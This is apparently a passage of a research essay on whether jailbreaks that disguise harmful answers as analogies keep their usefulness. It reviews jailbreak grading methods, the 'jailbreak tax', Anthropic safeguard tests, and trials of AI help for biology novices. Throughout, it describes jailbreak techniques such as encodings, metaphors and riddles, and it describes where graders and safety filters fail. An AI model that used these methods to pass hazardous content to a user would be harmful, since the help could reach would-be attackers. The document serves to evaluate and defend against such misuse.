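A case study can trace how something went wrong, such as how a team lost a skill when it moved. It can also prove that an outcome is possible. The Soviet programme, for example, had money, experts and documents and still fell short of its goals. But five cases are too few to estimate how often that happens.

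Five cases are also too few to separate the causes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has eight factors, including management style, foreign help and political priority, and several of them went wrong at once. Iraq chose staff for their loyalty, and the director of the South African programme diverted its resources for personal gain. Either problem might have ruined a programme even if its scientists had all the tacit knowledge they needed. One reviewer, Jacques Hymans, suggests that the Soviet programme did better than the Iraqi one because its scientists had more autonomy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees and points to constant political interference in Soviet laboratories. There are too few programmes to settle the matter with a statistical comparison.

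How high the barrier looks also depends on the definition of success. Hymans complained that the book never makes clear when a programme has succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three failed. For the same reason, she left out the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 attack in Oregon, which was crude and local. Hymans noted that South Africa's programme did accomplish its main task, supplying weapons for assassinations. The barrier that kept some programmes from building mass-casualty weapons may therefore not prevent smaller attacks.

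Researchers can study only the programmes they know about. If failed or abandoned programmes are more likely to come to light than successful secret ones, the known cases exaggerate the difficulty. But people who gave up within a week also leave no record, which makes the task look easier than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger. All five cases were also organizations. A person working alone doesn't have to deal with rival departments or party officials, but has no colleagues to learn from.

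### Weeks for some skills, years for others

Jia and colleagues object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty, which makes the barrier look uniformly high. They estimate how long a newcomer would need to learn each type of laboratory skill. The last column of the table gives rough counterparts from pottery, which their estimates do not cover.

| Skill | Time to learn in a laboratory | Counterpart in pottery |
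|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without | kneading air out of clay |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | weeks to months | taking a pot from shaping to firing |
| Recognizing common failures | weeks to months | seeing that a pot cracked because it dried too fast |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | months to years | changing a firing to suit a different kiln |
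| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | years | finding out why a reliable glaze has begun to blister |

They accept that skills that take years to learn are an obstacle for novices, but they object to counting on inexperience as a safeguard when a task may need only skills that take weeks. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the quicker skills, they note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems.

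Many people learn laboratory skills, but most of those counted here presumably had courses, equipment and teachers. The numbers don't measure how many people would succeed alone, or how many tried and gave up. The estimated times rest largely on the SecureBio scientists' own experience, which totals about 60 years, and experts can misjudge what beginners find hard. Still, the distinction is sound, and it partly reconciles the two positions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes that tried to develop and produce working weapons, which took years of solving new problems. Jia and colleagues mainly consider people who follow a documented procedure.

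A disguised answer helps with some of these skills more than others. An analogy can convey the order of a procedure but is worse at describing common failures, because a list of what goes wrong with bread doesn't cover cracked glaze. For failures that no document covers, even a plain answer may not help much, unless the person can describe the problem to the model and get a useful diagnosis. That is much harder if every question and reply has to be about bread.

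### Separating the two losses

Someone who fails when working from an analogous answer may have lacked written knowledge that the analogy left out, such as a kiln temperature, or tacit knowledge that no text supplies. Researchers need to measure these gaps separately, because a clearer analogy or a web search might supply the temperature, but only practice or a teacher would improve the person's manual skill.

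Suppose that four groups of 100 beginners try to make a pot that holds water. With the internet alone, 10 succeed. Adding the analogous answer raises this to 20, and adding the plain answer instead raises it to 40. The fourth group gets the plain answer and also watches a potter silently demonstrate the hand movements, and 80 succeed. Disguising the answer therefore reduces the number of successes by 20, while the lack of a demonstration reduces it by 40 even for people with the plain answer. The analogous answer adds 10 successes over the internet alone and the plain answer adds 30, so the analogous answer retains one third of the uplift.

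The losses may also interact. A beginner who has handled damp clay is more likely to realize that a baker's hot oven would burst the pot, so practice could help people correct an analogy as well as carry it out. Adding a fifth group that receives both the analogous answer and the demonstration would test this.

With only the first two groups, researchers would see an uplift of 10 points and could easily attribute the other 80 failures to poor manual skill. They would then miss that a better analogy that conveyed everything in the plain answer could triple the uplift, even if nobody's manual skill improved.

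## Tests of how much usable content survives in a disguised AI answer

To study disguised answers without asking anyone to act on them, researchers can grade what models write in response to jailbreaks. The easiest method is to count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. This overstates the harm, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

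Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how much a test can overstate a jailbreak's success. An earlier paper had reported that one jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to forbidden questions and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A program that only searched for refusal phrases scored the same replies 0.48 higher on average than the people did.

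Their own grader, StrongREJECT, is a language model that receives the forbidden question, the reply and scoring instructions. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A vague reply (0.25) that sounds fairly convincing (0.75) therefore scores 0.5. On average, these scores were only about 0.01 higher than the human ratings.

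The choice of grader still greatly changes the results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreaks on three small models. The average success rate was 68.3% when they counted non-refusals and 26.8% when an AI grader followed StrongREJECT's instructions. For one jailbreak, the rate fell from 96.0% to 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies they examined for that jailbreak only restated the request. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used 330 replies, none of which were refusals. Human annotators had labelled only 73 of them (22%) as successful.

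Counting non-refusals is still a reasonable way to test safeguards. A model should refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon whether or not its explanation would be correct, so any other reply means the safeguard failed. But the count is misleading as an estimate of how much help people got.

A high StrongREJECT score doesn't show uplift either. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A model could therefore get full marks on every question and give no uplift over the internet alone.

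The score also does not show that the answer is correct. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies from models that had chosen to give a false answer that looked harmful, though they did not check that every reply was false. Five existing graders accepted between 57% and 96% of the replies as successful jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT was the most lenient. Wu and colleagues also rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to guides so that some steps came before others they depended on. StrongREJECT had accepted 136 of the guides in the right order, and it still accepted 134 of those after the steps were rearranged.

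Wu and colleagues built a stricter grader that looks up each step on the web and checks the order of the steps. It rejected between 22% and 51% of the earlier "successes" in three of four collections and none in the fourth. It still accepted 42% of the deliberately false replies. It could also accept instructions that lacked detail, such as "tighten until secure". This is a serious weakness for grading analogous answers, which tend to keep the structure of a procedure but not its details.

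Companies and outside testers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, noting that no agreed framework exists. According to IT Brief New Zealand, one of the scale's four measures is how much capability the user gains.

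### Questions with known answers

Few people can judge the quality of instructions for a weapon. Even an expert would not know whether the same model would have written better ones without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using questions with known answers.

They first made models refuse these questions. Sometimes they told the model not to discuss the subject, and sometimes they trained it to refuse. In a third version they reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that a sum about apples became a sum about bombs, and the model's ordinary safeguards did the rest. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's accuracy that is lost:

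tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when obtained through a jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 60% right through a jailbreak, the tax is 30 divided by 90, or one third. The 60% is measured only on the questions that the model answered. A jailbreak that gets an answer to one question in five, with no loss of accuracy, therefore has a tax of zero, even though the user gets no answer to the other four.

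Nikolić and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it answers through a jailbreak, in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with the largest losses in mathematics, and reached 26% on Claude. Jailbreaks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, so a success rate alone is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the training to refuse can't have destroyed the models' ability to answer.

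As a control, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded the dangerous-sounding problems to be about unicorns, potions and other harmless oddities, to check that strange wording wasn't causing the mistakes. The largest LLaMA model got 95% of the ordinary school problems right but only 52% of these, without any jailbreak. Changing the subject may therefore reduce a model's accuracy even when the arithmetic stays the same. But some of the problems had probably stopped making sense after two rounds of rewriting, and newer models might do much better.

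### Anthropic's measurements in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar test of Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. The model scored 74% without a jailbreak, 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. The first disguise lowered the score by 25 points, a tax of about 34%, and the second lowered it by 42 points, a tax of about 57%.

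Because each question has four options, guessing alone would get about 25% right. The model's score fell from 49 points above that level to 7, a loss of 86%. The tax formula ignores guessing, so it can understate a severe loss on a multiple-choice test. Arithmetic problems have no such baseline, which may partly explain why the largest taxes in Nikolić and colleagues' study came from mathematics.

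The 57% figure does not measure the loss from using an analogy. Cunningham and colleagues had seen testers disguise answers with metaphors and riddles, but neither of the two jailbreaks in this test produced answers that can be understood only when read with the question. Anthropic also warned that the loss varied between jailbreaks, and that attackers could probably find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

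A second group at Anthropic soon found much smaller losses. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones, but the rows are not directly comparable because some give the range across jailbreaks and others give an average.

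| Study | Model | Test | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 70B | school mathematics | almost none to 91% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | reworded school mathematics | up to 26% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 | graduate-level science | 34% and 57% (two jailbreaks) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | five science tests | 33.1% on average |
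| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | five science tests | 7.7% on average |

The strongest jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed safeguards reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues think that stronger models lose less performance partly because they can work out disguised questions that weaker models can't. Nikolić and colleagues had earlier found that stronger models did not lose less, but they compared different sizes of one older model.

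The newer figures may overstate how well the jailbreaks work. Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and reported the best-scoring way for each jailbreak and test, but a user without the answers could not tell which way scored best. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current safeguards.

Losses were larger on tasks that need more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall of biology. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked through a longer task as an agent, and the average loss was 40%.

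A small loss in accuracy could grow in this way over several steps. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row and a jailbreak lowers the chance of each by 7.7%, the chance of getting all ten right falls by 55%, since 0.923 to the tenth power is about 0.45. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. A person who tests each step before going on would lose much less.

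Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on lost accuracy to argue that a model is safe. That seems right for the jailbreaks they tested, but analogies may behave differently. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the text into some kind of code, which a reader with the key can reverse exactly, whereas an analogy has no exact inverse. A stronger model might choose a better analogy and make fewer mistakes in it, but it can't express a kiln temperature in terms of bread if nothing about bread corresponds to it.

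Tests of later models have measured other things. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It put the cost at under $300 each for Grok and Gemini, while the safeguards of the other two held. That cost doesn't indicate how accurate the resulting answers are.

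### The grader's problem

Suppose a tester asks a model how to fire a clay pot and gets a reply entirely about baking bread. The grader, a potter, takes an hour's rest for the dough to mean days of drying for the clay, and a hot oven to mean a kiln that starts cool. The potter rates the reply fairly specific (0.75) and entirely convincing (1), which gives a StrongREJECT score of about 0.88. A beginner following the same reply would put a damp pot into a hot kiln, where the pot would burst.

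The reply never mentioned the drying time or the cool kiln. The potter filled in both without noticing, and also did the translation that the beginner would have had to do. A high harmfulness score for an analogous answer may therefore reflect the grader's knowledge rather than the answer's content. An AI grader has the same problem if its training data covered pottery.

The standard graders are all open to this error. Mu compared six graders, including StrongREJECT, and each receives the original question along with the reply. StrongREJECT had the second-highest agreement with human annotators, but the annotators also saw the question, so this agreement is weak evidence of how much a reader who hasn't seen the question could learn from the reply.

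The information an AI judge receives can matter more than the judge's ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that received only a system's output with judges that also received the material needed to check it. On a fact-checking test where guessing would score 0.5, the best judge without the material scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. This suggests that a jailbreak grader's score could also change a great deal with the information that accompanies the reply, although the task was not jailbreak grading.

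A safety filter works better when it can check a reply together with the question. Anthropic found that some disguised replies look harmless alone but become recognizable as harmful beside the question. When it replaced separate filters for questions and replies with one that reads both, successful jailbreaks fell by more than half. A filter should catch a disguised answer even if only an expert could use it, but anyone estimating uplift has to separate those answers from ones that would help a beginner.

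A fair grader would know what the beginner wanted to do, but no more about pottery, the target domain, than the beginner does. Hiding the question from the grader would not solve the problem, because the beginner knows the question and can use it as a hint. A grader who sees only the reply better represents someone who finds the text later and thinks it is only about bread.

Evidence from education suggests that an AI grader may not be good at pretending to be a beginner. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested more than 20 models on how well they could judge which exam questions students find hard. Strong performance on the questions often made a model worse at this, even when it was told to act as a student of a particular level. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which models weaker at mathematics reproduced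 real students' results better than stronger ones did. It also cautions that a model can be too weak, because its mistakes may differ from students' mistakes.

Extra instructions may not change a grader's verdict much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI safety judges kept the same verdict on a large majority of examples after receiving new context. Verdicts changed mainly on examples where the judges probably had less prior knowledge. Telling such a judge that the reader has never worked with clay might therefore have little effect on subjects where it has more prior knowledge.

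Graders can also underestimate harm. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* found that AI judges tend to base their verdicts on toxic-sounding language. An analogous answer about bread contains none, so such a judge could score it as harmless even if it would help a beginner considerably. The score alone doesn't show which of the two errors is larger.

One easy check would be to give the grader a bread recipe from a cookbook and ask how well it explains the firing of a pot. The recipe wasn't written about pottery, so if it scores nearly as high as the model's reply, most of the score came from what the grader read into the text. Another check would be to have a beginner rewrite the model's reply in terms of pottery, and then have a potter grade the result. The potter would then use their knowledge to find the beginner's mistakes instead of silently correcting them.

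### An accurate answer in a reader's hands

Questions with known answers avoid the grader's problem, but only because no reader has to interpret the reply. In Anthropic's multiple-choice tests, the model picks the final letter, so if it reasoned in disguised terms, it also translated that reasoning back. The score measures what the model can still work out under a jailbreak, not what a person could recover from its reply.

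The reader also has to recognize a good answer. Many jailbreak tests let the model try several times and count a question as answered if any reply passes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a jailbreak with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries, if the tries are independent. The grader then picks out the reply that passed. A novice with 90 replies about bread, one of which contains sound advice for pots, has to find that reply without a grader.

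Mistakes matter more when they are hard to see. If a jailbroken model gets a third of its answers wrong, the reader can discard wrong answers that are gibberish and ask again, but may waste days on fluent ones. The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, is the same in both cases. An analogy probably makes mistakes harder to see, because a reply can be good advice about bread and still be wrong about the hidden subject. A beginner who checks it against a baking book will not find the mistake.

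People can also make up for a model's mistakes by looking things up or asking again, so the jailbreak tax doesn't measure the share of uplift that people lose when an answer arrives by analogy. A model could keep all its accuracy and still give no uplift if its readers can't translate its replies.

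## Trials that gave novices direct help from AI

Several research groups have given novices a task and access to AI models, then counted how many succeeded. They did not disguise any answers, so they measured the uplift from plain help, which is the denominator of the retained share. If plain help gives novices almost no uplift, whether an analogous answer could still help them depends largely on why the plain help failed.

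### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. To count as novices, participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory experience.

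The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out a procedure, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, without the AI answers that search engines now provide. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

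| Result | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main measure of success would be finishing all three. On that measure, the uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person.

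With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They later calculated the trial's chance of detecting smaller effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures), raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

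The AI group did better at growing cells, by 13.5 points. Chance alone would produce a lead that large about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the lead was 17 points and less likely to be due to chance, but that comparison is less reliable because people may have kept coming when their work was going well. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The control group's result may be more surprising, since people usually learn this skill from a mentor and more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. That fits the SecureBio scientists' view that newcomers can learn some laboratory skills within weeks.

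After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, though it may have had no effect or even lowered the success rate. A 1.42-fold increase would raise a success rate of 5% to about 7%, and a rate of 50% to 71%.

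The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. People who got further in eight weeks might have finished in twelve, but the trial was too short to test this.

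In the trial by Hong and colleagues, prior experience in biology did not measurably change how much AI helped. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people with partial training gain the most. The researchers could test the effect of experience only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the others. Participants also had similar backgrounds, with 84% scoring 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. The trial excluded everyone with real laboratory practice, so it can't show whether such practice changes how much AI helps.

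The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Video can show tacit knowledge that text tends to leave out, such as how a technique looks. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to judge from a photograph whether their cells looked healthy. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it raised their estimates of how much it would have helped.

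A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had a result more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. The work took three days. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

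We also learn little from the pilot about what novices can do alone, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five participants with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three out of five for the control group, but the successes it describes add up to two.

The study's observations may be more useful than its counts. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its replies were often so detailed that volunteers lost time sifting through them.

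### Answering questions at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when the task was to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Novices got about 5% right with the internet alone and over 17% when they also had AI models, an uplift of roughly 12 percentage points.

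In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe this result as "4.16× more accurate", which is easy to misread because 4.16 is an odds ratio, as they indicate where they give its interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracies, 17% and 5%, is about 3.4. An accuracy of 5% means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, or odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. From a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

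The samples were small and mixed. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English literature and film, worked through about 200 questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Each person served as their own comparison, which removes differences in ability between the groups. But some of the ten may have been unusually good with AI, since some participants in the study had experience testing language models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience did the coding and longer tasks. Most of them did one task, either with AI or without it.

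On two of the virology tests, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. The novices with AI scored 28% on one, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to an hour and a half. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 33% compared with 25%.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On that molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. They evidently discarded many correct answers. They were also too sure of their final choices. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

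Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. About 90% of participants with AI did not indicate in their written comments that they had trouble getting past them. This measure is weak, because someone can fail to get an answer without mentioning it. Still, it suggests that people rarely needed anything as elaborate as an analogy to get answers from these models, which date from the first half of 2025.

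### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap between these studies comes from the choice of statistic. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, while 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Expressed as ratios of success rates, the results are about 3.4 and 1.4, which is still a large difference. Differences between the models can't explain the rest, since both studies used models from the same period. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the laboratory trial had switched the classifiers off and still found less uplift.

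The main reason is probably that the computer-based study graded only written answers, so participants could copy a correct answer from the model and score full marks without understanding it. Participants in the laboratory study had to use the same kind of answer to produce living cells.

The computer tasks also came with questions that biologists had written in precise technical language, and a novice could paste these into a model. In the laboratory, participants had a goal and equipment but had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to ask useful follow-up questions or recognize a wrong reply.

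The internet also helped the control group more in the laboratory than on test questions. It shows people how to hold a pipette, but it seldom contains the answer to a question that an expert wrote to be hard to look up. One result in Zhang and colleagues' study supports this explanation. AI gave novices no measurable advantage on the longest virology problem, the only one for which everybody received the published paper that the task was based on. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to be reliable. This evidence is imperfect because the instructions accidentally left out part of the task.

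The laboratory trial's main measure required success at three tasks. Suppose that AI raises the success rate on one task from 50% to 60% and leaves the other two at 30%. If the tasks are independent, the share of people who finish all three rises from 4.5% to 5.4%, a difference too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Some people thought the laboratory trial confirmed that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, whatever text they are given. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough. Better models would help novices much more if the second explanation is right, so the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

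In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on DNA assembly. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a model ought to be able to help.

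In the original trial, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials counted as having requested the right ones, and 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and their notebooks show that they often used the wrong ones. Mistakes in the lab work therefore don't explain all the failures among the roughly four in five who had requested the right materials but didn't succeed.

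| Stage | People in the AI group | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. The other 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied.

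Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the hands-on success rate could have been at most 41%, because people with the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. If all 60 had used the right pieces and method and done as well as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose carefully at the computer may also have worked more carefully in the laboratory.

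The conversations show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which Hong and colleagues had also noticed. The notebooks alone can't establish this, because a person who recorded a wrong choice may have ignored good advice or never asked for any. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Wrong advice therefore explains part of the failure, and poor manual technique explains another part. The breakdown covers only the AI group, so it can't show how much uplift correct advice would have produced.

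Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. Poorly written prompts also threw off the older models much more easily. This matters for novices, who often don't know which details a model needs, and may matter even more for people who disguise their questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift. Better advice would not help the 17 people who failed at the bench unless the model could also diagnose what went wrong.

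### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would finish all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions.

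| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. This could partly be chance, since there were only 17 of them, but it fits the evidence that experts misjudge how a task or a text looks to a novice. They mostly misjudged how hard the tasks are, overestimating the control group's success more than fourfold. They expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the others did. Their predicted rise from 30% to 40% is a 1.3-fold increase, not far from the 1.42-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task.

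After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would finish if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions assume slow improvement, but the 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that ruined people's plans, which is some reason to expect faster improvement. Parry and colleagues also note that AI models have been improving on tests faster than most forecasters expected.

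The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The results lowered their median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled their original estimate. The trial supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so it did not test much of what makes an attack hard.

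### Novices or people who already know a lot

Some critics object that trials with novices measure the wrong thing, because people with training can benefit from better models before novices can. Trained people ask good questions and spot bad answers. If regulators wait until novices succeed, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for years. The critics add that some past attackers were trained. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology.

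The usual reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million would carry out an attack if they could, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. This calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and ignores how much more likely a trained person is to succeed. The two arguments are compatible, since testing trained people may give earlier warning while novices account for more of the eventual danger.

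Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, contain some evidence on trained people. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons to write a complete laboratory procedure for a demanding virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The six people who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

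Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. A test that recorded only success or failure would have scored every group at 0% and shown no uplift, although the model clearly improved the plans. Comparing separate trials is risky even when failures are counted. Ten people who had used the still older Opus 4.5 in a previous trial averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours to work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days instead of three.

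The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it. If trained biologists can't correct a model's remaining mistakes, novices are unlikely to.

In a separate exercise for the same card, experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model often said it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field. The same doubt applies to anyone who reports that an AI model was useful for an unfamiliar task, including novices answering a trial questionnaire.

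In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported an exercise that bears on people with neighbouring expertise. Teams of biologists and specialists in using AI had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This suggests that direct help from a strong model can bring people from a neighbouring field nearly level with experts, at least in written plans. The exercise had no teams without AI, however, so it could not measure uplift or test the opinion of seven of nine participants that the task would have been impossible without the model.

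Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses.

Some of Anthropic's statements about uplift are judgements rather than trial results. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It also concluded that the model stayed below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this conclusion "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but it was less sure how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

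### Whether plain help sets an upper limit

A developer might argue from the laboratory trial that analogous answers are harmless because they would give novices no uplift. Plain help gave novices no measurable uplift in that trial. The developer would reason that an analogous answer can't help more than a plain answer to the same question, since it contains no more information and the reader also has to translate it.

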